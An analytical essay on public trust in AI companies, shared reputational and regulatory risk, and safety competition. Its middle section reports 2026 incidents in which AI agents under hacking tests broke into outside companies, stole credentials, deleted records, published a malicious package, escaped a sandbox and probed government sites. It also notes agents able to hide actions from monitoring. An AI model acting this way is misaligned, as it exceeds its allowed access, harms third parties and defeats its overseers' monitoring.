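YouGov asked people in Britain specifically about AI companies. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% had an unfavourable opinion of them, compared with 50% for Big Tech and 64% for social media companies. Among people who used AI daily, 41% had a favourable opinion of AI companies and 34% an unfavourable one. Among those who never used it, 76% had an unfavourable opinion. Using AI may improve people's opinions of the companies, or people who dislike the companies may avoid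 their products.

None of these results shows whether people tell the companies apart. In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) named six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked whether people had "strong feelings, positive or negative, about any of these companies". Most had little to say because they didn't know enough to distinguish them.

People have also heard of some AI products more than others. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which gave 1,690 adults a list of AI tools and models, 90% had heard of ChatGPT and 83% of Gemini, but only 51% each of Claude and Grok. Someone who has never heard of Claude can't think it safer than ChatGPT. If ChatGPT is the only AI product a person knows well, its failures may shape that person's view of all the others.

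People who do know the companies rate them differently. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust over the year. xAI, the maker of Grok, fell furthest, by 5.5 points, while Gemini gained six. The widespread decline could reflect distrust of AI in general, but Gemini's gain shows that a brand can gain trust while most others lose it.

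Politics explains some of these differences. In the Axios Harris poll of company reputations, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024 (Axios, 2026). Anthropic's gap was only one point (The Washington Times, 2026). But each company's score came from about 325 responses, and people rated only companies they said they knew (The Harris Poll, 2026). Splitting so few responses by party makes the gaps uncertain, and the respondents were better informed than the general public.

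In another *Focus Poll* by Slingshot Strategies, opinions of Grok depended less on the product than on what people already thought of Elon Musk. Some of the differences in how people view AI companies may therefore have little to do with how safely they think each company behaves.

### Distrusting AI but still using it

An AI company can lose reputation and gain customers from a rival's accident. Suppose a user values product A at 8, its rival B at 7, and using no AI at 0. An accident at A lowers the user's value for A by 4 and for B by 2. The user now values A at 4 and B at 5, and switches to B. Another user, who valued A at 2 and B at 1, now values them at −2 and −1 and uses neither. B's net gain depends on how many users react in each way. If the accident had lowered the value of both products by the same amount, nobody would have had a reason to switch from A to B.

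Blame and distrust can also differ. In Manoli and colleagues' first experiment, participants judged a chatbot that sabotaged its coworkers less harshly than a human who did the same (4.53 against 5.30), but the chatbot's misconduct hurt its group's reputation at least as much as the human's did. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which a brand suffered less when an algorithm caused harm than when a person did. A company could therefore receive little blame for its own AI's failure while its rivals still lost some trust.

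Distrust has so far driven few people away from AI. In February 2026, 58% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI little or not at all, but 63% had used it. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that use was rising while opinions worsened. Even so, use might have risen faster without the distrust, and some people use AI because their employers expect them to.

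Even direct experience of errors often does little to change users' trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that 49% of users said chatbots stating falsehoods as fact had not changed their trust, while 31% described a significant loss. Many trusted the answers for some purposes and checked them for others, so they could keep using the product without relying on it for anything important.

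In three of Longoni and colleagues' studies, people who read about an algorithm's failure were 0.5 to 1.0 points less willing, on a seven-point scale, to apply for government help that relied on another algorithm. They could not choose a different agency, so they could avoid the algorithm only by going without the help. Chatbot users can usually switch to a competitor, so I doubt that a failure at one company would make people abandon AI as they abandoned airships. But distrust that falls equally on every AI company could still hurt them all by increasing public support for restrictions, even if no customer left.

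## The AI agent breaches of 2026: who bore the damage

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies or their contractors were testing how well the models could hack while working as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. These accidents provide limited evidence about whether people blame one AI developer or all of them, because so many of the developers had an accident of their own.

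### What the agents reached

The first known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had got into some internal datasets and obtained several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they had attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, taken administrator-level control of one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings.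 OpenAI had found an earlier compromise in its research systems on 5 July and restarted its hacking tests two days later. The agents reached the public internet on 8 July.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins by different versions of its model, Claude:

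- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of the test. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour. It then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
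- An internal research model broke into one company's web application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, from January, that it had missed in its first search.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

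A week later OpenAI disclosed a different kind of incident, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents found developer keys for Department of Education data and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Neither case appears to have exposed anything secret. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

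The direct harm therefore fell mostly on organisations that do not compete with the developers. Hugging Face had to replace credentials and work out what the agents had done. Even a supplier could have to defend its reputation. After OpenAI's agents broke into an application that a customer ran on the cloud service Modal, Modal confirmed that its own platform had not been breached.

### A contractor in common

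Irregular, a start-up that tests the security of AI models, was involved in both the Anthropic and Meta cases. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the connection open. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration during Irregular's testing.

If two developers use the same contractor, it may be reasonable to distrust both after an accident at one. Anthropic and Meta both used Irregular, and someone who trusted Meta less for that reason after Anthropic's disclosure would have been proved right within a week. That person would have been inferring a shared weakness, not blaming Meta for Anthropic's conduct.

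Irregular does not account for every incident, though. OpenAI's agents escaped from OpenAI's own test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

These mistakes also affected other testing organisations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, not just those run by Irregular. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to adopt new practices, including continuous monitoring and a check before each test that the model could not reach the internet. Careful testers therefore lost time and took on extra work because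 of somebody else's error, but this spillover fell on the developers' contractors and not on their rivals.

### How the press grouped the companies

Headlines usually named the company responsible, but reporters soon began to count cases across companies. On 31 July, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as the second major AI lab that month to disclose real hacks by its models. A month later Nolan (2026), also in Fortune, called the company the second leading lab to reveal a pause in training. By late September, Condon was writing about mounting reports of rogue agents and about pressure on "AI labs" in general. When Anthropic announced another delay in November, KTVU followed the news with a list of incidents at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

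Grouping the companies was mostly fair, since each had disclosed a breach. But the list also says ChatGPT hacked into Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an internal research model it never planned to release, and a smaller part to a test version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming ChatGPT linked the breach to the AI product Americans know best.

Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its findings, then listed ways in which its own incidents were "quite different". It said, for example, that it had found them itself and that Claude had used an existing opening rather than breaking out. It also said they were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. ExxonMobil's chief executive had drawn a similar contrast between his company and BP in 2010.

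Anthropic revised the part about alignment after studying the records more closely. It concluded that its models had reasoned in biased and reckless ways, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. Anthropic had a good reason to publish quickly, but the episode suggests some caution about a developer's early account of how it differs from a rival, even when the developer is fairly open.

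### Polls, customers and investors

The polls don't clearly show how the breaches affected public opinion. Quinnipiac had already found opinions of AI worsening in March, before any of these disclosures, so an unfavorable poll in the autumn might only reflect the earlier trend. In Navigator Research's polls, opinions improved between early September and early October, when Google disclosed its breaches and OpenAI paused training and held back a model. The pause may have reassured people, or the change may have been mostly sampling error. Navigator's comparison also starts after the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it can't show how people reacted to those.

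In an October AP-NORC poll, a majority said AI was developing too fast, but that result is also hard to interpret. By then the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown, so some respondents may have been agreeing with the companies.

Customers had less to fear than FTX's depositors, who stood to lose their money. The models had broken in during tests that left out the safeguards on the products people buy. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. Separate filters in its coding tool would have stopped two of them. Customers could not find a developer without a breach by switching among OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so none of the four could easily win business by citing another's breach. Revenue would be a poor guide to any damage because use of AI was still growing,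 and a company could lose customers over a breach and still report higher sales.

Investors' reaction is just as hard to judge, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in July. Anthropic went public on 19 November, less than four months after disclosing its breaches, and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors were still willing to back it, but nobody knows how much it would have raised without the breaches.

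Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and fell roughly 35%, to about $1.3 trillion, by the end of the month. By then the breaches had been public for some time and a sell-off in AI shares had pulled down the wider market, so the breaches should not be blamed for the fall.

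### Whether developers paid for a rival's breach

Harm to all four companies would not prove that any of them suffered for another's conduct, because each could have suffered for its own. One way to separate the two is to look at how each of the other companies fared between OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and its own. For the first nine days, the public had no reason to think that Anthropic's models had broken into anything. The gap was 15 days for Meta and 59 days for Google.

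Suppose, as an invented example, that a regular survey shows trust in Google falling by two points between 21 July and 17 September, and by three more after Google's own disclosure. Only the first two points could be a spillover from other companies' breaches. One would also have to check how other technology brands fared over the same weeks, as McGuire and colleagues did for the oil companies after BP's spill. Google's parent company and Meta also had listed shares in July, so an event study is possible. But both earn most of their money from advertising, and a small change in what investors expected from AI could easily be obscured by other news.

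A developer with no breach would make a better test. KTVU's list does not include xAI, which lost the most trust of the leading AI brands in Morning Consult's report. But this looks like weak evidence of a spillover, because the loss covers a year that began before the breaches and opinions of xAI's Grok largely follow opinions of Elon Musk.

There is better evidence that OpenAI's breach made extra work for one rival. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its test records, only because of what OpenAI had disclosed. It had no sign at that point that Claude had broken into anything. Later that day, Anthropic found records suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking tests. Its work from then on was a response to its own problem.

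In those hours, OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic reason to look for a fault it already had, but did not bring blame on Anthropic. This matters for the theory of shared fate because a company can learn from a competitor's accident even if its own reputation is not at risk.

### What the developers paused, and why

After the breaches, both companies took expensive steps, several of which involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The table gives the date each company took the step or, for the last five rows, announced it.

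| Date (2026) | Step | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic stopped all hacking tests | Signs of internet access in its own records, which it searched because of OpenAI's disclosure |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack | Its own breach |
| 18 August | OpenAI revealed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold | Its own breach, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking ability |
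| 31 August | Anthropic revealed a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning | Its own breaches |
| 25 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, until 1 October | Its own agents' conduct |
| 28 September | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own test results |
| 30 November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and held back the general release of some models | A precaution, not a response to an incident |

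OpenAI did not put a total price on its pauses, though its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. The lost time may well have mattered more to a company racing its rivals, but outsiders cannot easily value it.

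In most of these cases the companies cited their own breaches or test results. The September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done on government websites, though The Straits Times links it to a research model that had used a configuration error that month to get limited internet access. Either way, the fault was OpenAI's. A few days later, its head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The new version was more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

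OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search in July and also persuaded Anthropic to strengthen the sealed environments in which it tests models, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of such an environment. But Anthropic's August post describes its pauses as a case of one company putting its own safety before speed, which it distinguishes from a slowdown coordinated across the industry.

The opening five-firm example helps explain why no peer had to apply pressure. In that example, a firm acting alone declined a safety practice that cost $8 million a year and saved it $5 million. If a breach convinces the firm that its yearly risk of an accident is 4% rather than 2%, the practice saves it $10 million, and it will pay for the practice without pressure. A rival's breach can have the same effect if it reveals a danger that both firms face.

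Anthropic had also slowed down before anyone disclosed a breach. In February it threw away three days of training on one model after seeing it cheat on its tasks. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and during the spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic described these steps in a post written after its breaches, when it had a strong reason to look careful. Still, they suggest that it would have taken some costly steps in 2026 even without the public embarrassment.

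A company's stated reasons are incomplete evidence of its motives, since few companies would admit to acting because a competitor had made them look bad. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated OpenAI's August pause as a move in a contest. It quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thought the pause was a good sign but warned that market pressure would affect how long such efforts lasted. Anthropic revealed its own pause 13 days after OpenAI did. Anthropic's pause was a response to its July incidents and may have begun before OpenAI's announcement, so rivalry better explains when Anthropic told the public than why it paused.

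### Anthropic's delay in November

An accident explains the last delay less well than the others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it in an essay that also called for stricter AI laws. The company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and that it would wait 14 days after training each more capable model before using it to help build a better one. Amodei called the six-week delay significant given the competition between American developers.

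An accident elsewhere could still have influenced the decision, since worry about AI had grown after the Hugging Face attack. But the announcement may be misleading about the timing. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, says that Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus about a delay of more than a month to protect the new model from theft, and had warned them that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. If so, Anthropic made the choice at least five weeks before the essay.

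The blog post also says that Anthropic released new versions of its leading models on 9 November, so the delay did not hold back what it was about to sell. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay was published. A large index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so it is unclear whether the rise means that investors didn't mind the delay.

Outsiders could not check the original start date, but a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which makes it more likely that Anthropic did postpone something. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company itself was not satisfied with its progress by January. OpenAI had let outsiders see more. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed its internal systems and reported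 several weaknesses in October, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

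## Fear of regulation as a stake all AI developers share

None of the four developers that disclosed breaches in 2026 clearly lost customers because of a rival's breach. A new law could still hurt them all if it applied to careful and careless companies alike, as the drilling moratorium did after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

Officials can sometimes single out the culprit, as California did when it suspended Cruise. But no American agency licenses language models, so after an AI disaster Congress could not withdraw one developer's licence and would probably write a general rule instead.

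### Acting first to keep the law away

Companies sometimes restrain themselves so that nobody bothers to pass a law. In 1995 six Wall Street firms agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives sales in an effort to head off legal limits. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, turn this idea into a model of pollution. Companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to campaign for a stricter law, which costs them time and money, and the companies lobby against them if they do. Citizens stay out of politics if

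*U*(*V*) ≥ *U*(*V* + *M*) − *m* − *f*.

*V* is the voluntary clean-up, *M* is the extra clean-up the law would require, and *U* is what a given amount of clean-up is worth to a citizen. *m* is the citizen's share of the cost of lobbying, and *f* is the cost of getting informed and organised.

In a simplified example, the law is worth 10 to each citizen and the companies' voluntary measures are worth 7. If campaigning for the law costs each citizen 4, they would net only 6, so they accept the voluntary measures. If the cost falls to 2, they would net 8, and the companies have to offer more to prevent a campaign. If campaigning costs almost nothing, the companies would have to offer nearly as much as the law would demand, so they may prefer to do nothing voluntarily and oppose the law. They also do nothing if campaigning costs so much that citizens would never start. Self-regulation is therefore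 most likely when a law is a serious threat but not inevitable.

Free riding makes self-regulation harder but not impossible, because a company may do its share if it knows its own refusal would bring on the law. Maxwell and colleagues, in the 1998 working-paper version, conclude that antitrust authorities should let companies agree on pollution limits. In their model, companies that can coordinate forestall a law in cases where companies acting separately would not. Citizens can gain too, because they get some clean-up without paying for a campaign.

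The study tested the model on 17 toxic chemicals that American law did not restrict at the time. Their releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States with more conservation group members per head, which the study treats as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation, had lower releases per dollar of goods their factories shipped. Because people may join such groups in response to local pollution, the study used membership predicted from factors such as education and voting. But these factors could be related to pollution in other ways, for instance through the kinds of factory a state attracts, so the result is suggestive at best.

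The finding that Responsible Care members cut their pollution no faster than other chemical companies is compatible with the idea that the threat of regulation leads companies to pollute less, because a threat of state regulation applies to every plant in the state, whether or not its owner belongs to the programme.

### When a promise turns into practice

Fear of regulation may push a company to make a promise but not to keep it. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were less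 likely to follow through.

The second finding seems to contradict Maxwell and colleagues, who treat the threat of regulation as the reason companies regulate themselves. The two may be compatible if a company facing a specific penalty signs whatever will satisfy the regulator, while general scrutiny keeps up the pressure after it has signed. Regulators may also threaten the companies they already expect to behave badly. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement, which is discouraging for AI because no federal inspectors routinely visit the developers.

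### What AI executives expect after a disaster

AI executives seem to fear a political backlash. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

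The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the November midterm elections and move fast to shut AI down. They also expected obstacles to this, because Congress might lack the expertise, the economy had come to depend on building data centres, and anyone could already download many capable models. They prepared mainly by hurrying to educate members of Congress, so that the companies could shape whatever laws followed the first disaster.

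Curi's story is evidence of a common fear but not of cooperation, because Curi does not say that the companies were planning together. It also relies heavily on unnamed insiders. OpenAI said that its exercises cover a range of scenarios that it doesn't treat as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Still, the story fits AI leaders' reported fear of a "Chernobyl-style event".

When Anthropic filed to go public in October, it warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* adds that the prospectus lists existential risks to humanity among its major risk factors. Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits,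 so the list is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks any of them is.

The developers may also be unable to prevent the accident they fear. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, and then asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell it. No agreement among the American companies would have stopped the theft. If something similar happened on a larger scale in America, Congress might restrict American developers for harm done mostly with a foreign model.

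### The FTC inquiry, and a White House against new limits

The closest thing to an industry-wide threat in late 2026 was an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. The FTC began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies that summer and confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The agency was worried about AI before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the breaches reportedly made its concerns more urgent. The inquiry also covers METR, which Anthropic and OpenAI had used to examine their incidents.

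On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models. Infobae reported that the FTC had taken no formal action against either company as of 4 November.

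The inquiry covers the industry, but any penalty would probably depend on what each company did. The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive conduct, so a developer that had told the truth about its safeguards would have much less to fear than one that hadn't. Each company therefore has a reason to check its own marketing but little reason to check a competitor's tests. Even a blameless company has to spend money answering the demands, but far less than a moratorium would cost it.

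The FTC has also tried to reassure the companies. ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* reports in French that an unnamed senior official said America had to win the race to superintelligence and that "we are not telling them to stop". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had said in early September that there were already plenty of laws to govern AI. President Trump called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX" that month, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), and then hosted the signing of a voluntary accord he described as "morally" binding.

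One measure does apply to all AI companies. A task force created by Trump and co-chaired by Ferguson has ordered them to report safety incidents immediately. Short and Toffel found that companies kept their promises when regulators were watching them, but here the government depends on the companies to tell it what happened, and Anthropic and OpenAI had been slow to report some incidents.

The five-firm example shows why a president's opposition to new laws matters. The safety practice there cost a firm 8 a year and saved it 5, in millions of dollars, by lowering its yearly risk of an accident from 2% to 1%. Now suppose that an accident at any firm leads, with probability *q*, to a ban that costs all five firms another $1 billion each. The practice then saves the firm that adopts it

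5 + 10*q*.

The practice saves a firm more than 8 if *q* is above 30%, so a firm that takes the threat of a ban seriously enough will adopt it without pressure from its rivals. If the government's opposition to new laws lowers *q* to 10%, the practice saves only 6, and the firm declines it again.

Maxwell and colleagues expect little self-regulation when regulation is very unlikely or when it is too likely to forestall, and AI developers may face both situations. Executives told Curi that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, so voluntary restraint could hardly forestall it. After a disaster, strict rules might look so likely that restraint would no longer help. The developers' best reason to spend on safety is then to prevent the disaster, but that reason is weaker for a company that thinks one will happen somewhere within a year regardless of what it does.

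### Paying for lobbying instead

A company that fears a law can try to prevent either the accident that would prompt it or the law itself. In the example, the five firms together have about one accident every ten years if none adopts the safety practice. With *q* at 40%, the threat of a ban costs each firm an average of 40 a year. A lobbying campaign that lowers *q* to 10% saves each firm 30 a year, while adopting the practice reduces a firm's own expected loss from a ban by only 4. The campaign also lowers the value of the practice to a firm from 9 to 6, so a firm that would have adopted it no longer does.

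The sums going into politics are large compared with the budgets of industry safety bodies. Axios reported that Leading the Future, a political fund, had raised more than $125 million by early 2026 from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. That is more than INPO's yearly budget of about $110 million and nearly 40 times what GIFCT spent in 2024. The comparison is rough, because much of the money came from investors and AI developers also fund safety work internally.

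Even if AI developers share a fear of regulation, they disagree about which regulation to fear. Leading the Future belongs to a group of funds that promote innovation and oppose a patchwork of different state laws. The usual remedy for a patchwork is federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. Anthropic supports Public First Action, a group that wants more regulation, and has proposed a transparency framework for AI companies and limits on exports of sensitive technology. So a senior figure at one leading developer has helped pay for a campaign that Anthropic, a rival, opposes.

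A company that says it wants regulation can oppose state laws without being hypocritical. Fifty sets of rules could cost far more to follow than one set without making anybody safer. But federal pre-emption can remove state rules and put little in their place, so one sign of a developer's sincerity is whether it would accept the state rules until Congress passes something at least as strict.

Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, wrote that tech companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards no government had yet required, such as a formal policy, which it did not yet have, for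 publicly reporting serious incidents.

The economists de Bettignies and Robinson show that a firm may lobby for bad rules and then profit from being a "good citizen" under them. A developer that opposed compulsory audits and then advertised its voluntary ones would fit their model. Companies can also use voluntary programmes to argue against stricter ones. According to a 1990 article cited by Maxwell and colleagues, Union Carbide had already used Responsible Care as a reason to refuse more demanding environmental practices.

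### Developers who ask for binding rules

By July 2026, the heads of three leading developers were asking for some form of binding oversight, each proposing a different existing body as the model. The table follows Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

| Proposer | Model | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency could block a model's release from the first day |
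| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers | The industry would fund a standards body under federal supervision; its reviews would start as voluntary and could become a condition of selling |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency | An American-led forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply |

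These requests conflict with the idea that developers only want to avoid regulation. A company may welcome a rule that binds its rivals, because it can then slow down without falling behind. In the five-firm example, all the firms are better off if everyone adopts the practice, so each would support a law requiring it, even though none would adopt it voluntarily.

Critics suspect a different motive, shutting out smaller rivals. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that strict rules would require. If complying costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. Warnings about danger can also help the large companies by reinforcing the idea that only a few firms can build AI safely, as Axios (2026) observed in March.

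The three proposals partly address this charge, because they cover only the small class of models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A start-up that builds an app on another company's model would be exempt, but the rules would still apply to a new company trying to train its own frontier model, which is the kind of competitor the leaders have most reason to fear. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a dispute within the industry over whether spreading powerful AI is safer than containing it. Those who think spreading it is safer would object to such rules even if the cost were trivial.

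The charge is stronger against some proposals than others. Amodei's agency could block Anthropic's own models from the start, which would hurt its sales. Altman's forum would enforce its rules partly through access to frontier models, and the companies that own those models might influence who gets it. Under Hassabis's plan, the industry would pay for the body that judges newcomers, so that body's independence would depend heavily on the federal supervisor. A rule that keeps out careless developers will also keep out some small ones, and a fair test is whether a small developer that takes enough care can still get in.

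## Safety as a selling point among AI developers

A developer that can't get a law to bind its rivals may still hope they will copy its safeguards. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stricter safeguards once a model passed certain thresholds, such as the ability to help make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) writes that it hoped for a contest in which developers are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". It also hoped such policies would become industry standards or shape future laws.

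Anthropic's assessment is that this partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies built filters against bioweapon content that resemble Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Some of this might have happened anyway. The filters are better evidence that developers compete on safety than the frameworks are, because writing a framework takes little effort. But the filters are still a fairly easy test of that competition, since Anthropic says it could maintain comparable safeguards on its own.

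### When customers pay for safety

The argument depends on somebody rewarding the safer company. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, models this for airlines. A passenger's benefit from a flight is

*U* = *v* − *θ*(1 − *S*) − *p*,

where *v* is the value of everything except safety, *S* is the probability of avoiding a crash, *θ* is how much the passenger would mind being in one, and *p* is the fare. If one airline is safer (*H*) and another is cheaper (*L*), passengers prefer the safer one when

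*θ* > (*p*ᴴ − *p*ᴸ) / (*S*ᴴ − *S*ᴸ).

Suppose one AI supplier has a 1% yearly chance of an incident that harms a customer, its rival has a 3% chance, and the safer one charges $2,000 more a year. Customers who would lose more than $100,000 in an incident should pay the extra. If customers believe the risks differ by only half a percentage point, that threshold rises to $400,000, and if they see no difference, nobody pays the extra.

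The model casts doubt on a race to the top in safety even if customers are well informed. Two firms earn most when their safety levels are far apart, because they then compete less on price. A firm known for safety therefore loses some of its advantage when a rival catches up, and the rival may do better by staying less safe and charging less. Firms offer similar levels of safety if customers all want about the same amount. If customers can't judge safety at all, competition pushes it down to the level that minimises a firm's own costs. A firm with a good reputation can cut its precautions and keep charging the same price, since it may go years without an accident.

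### The Pentagon dispute as a test

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits Anthropic wanted to place on military uses of its models. On 27 February OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic in classified work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the contract's value at up to $200 million.

Consumers responded quickly. Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT about four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Claude's American downloads rose 37% on the 27th and another 51% on the 28th, and on 2 March they passed ChatGPT's for the first time.

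The shift was smaller than those figures suggest. ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily users in America than in the previous week. Its worldwide mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so the 10% jump in Claude's daily users on 2 March equalled less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's audience. Claude had also already climbed most of the way up Apple's chart from 124th place a month earlier.

Business customers had a reason to leave Anthropic after the Pentagon formally named the company a supply chain risk (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). The analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) that enterprises would put "pencils down" on projects with Anthropic. Anthropic's finance chief said in a court filing that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting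 could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). He was asking a judge to act, so he had reason to stress the worst case.

Ramp, an expense management company, tracks which AI suppliers its business customers pay. The table shows the share paying each company.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | about 35% |
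| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

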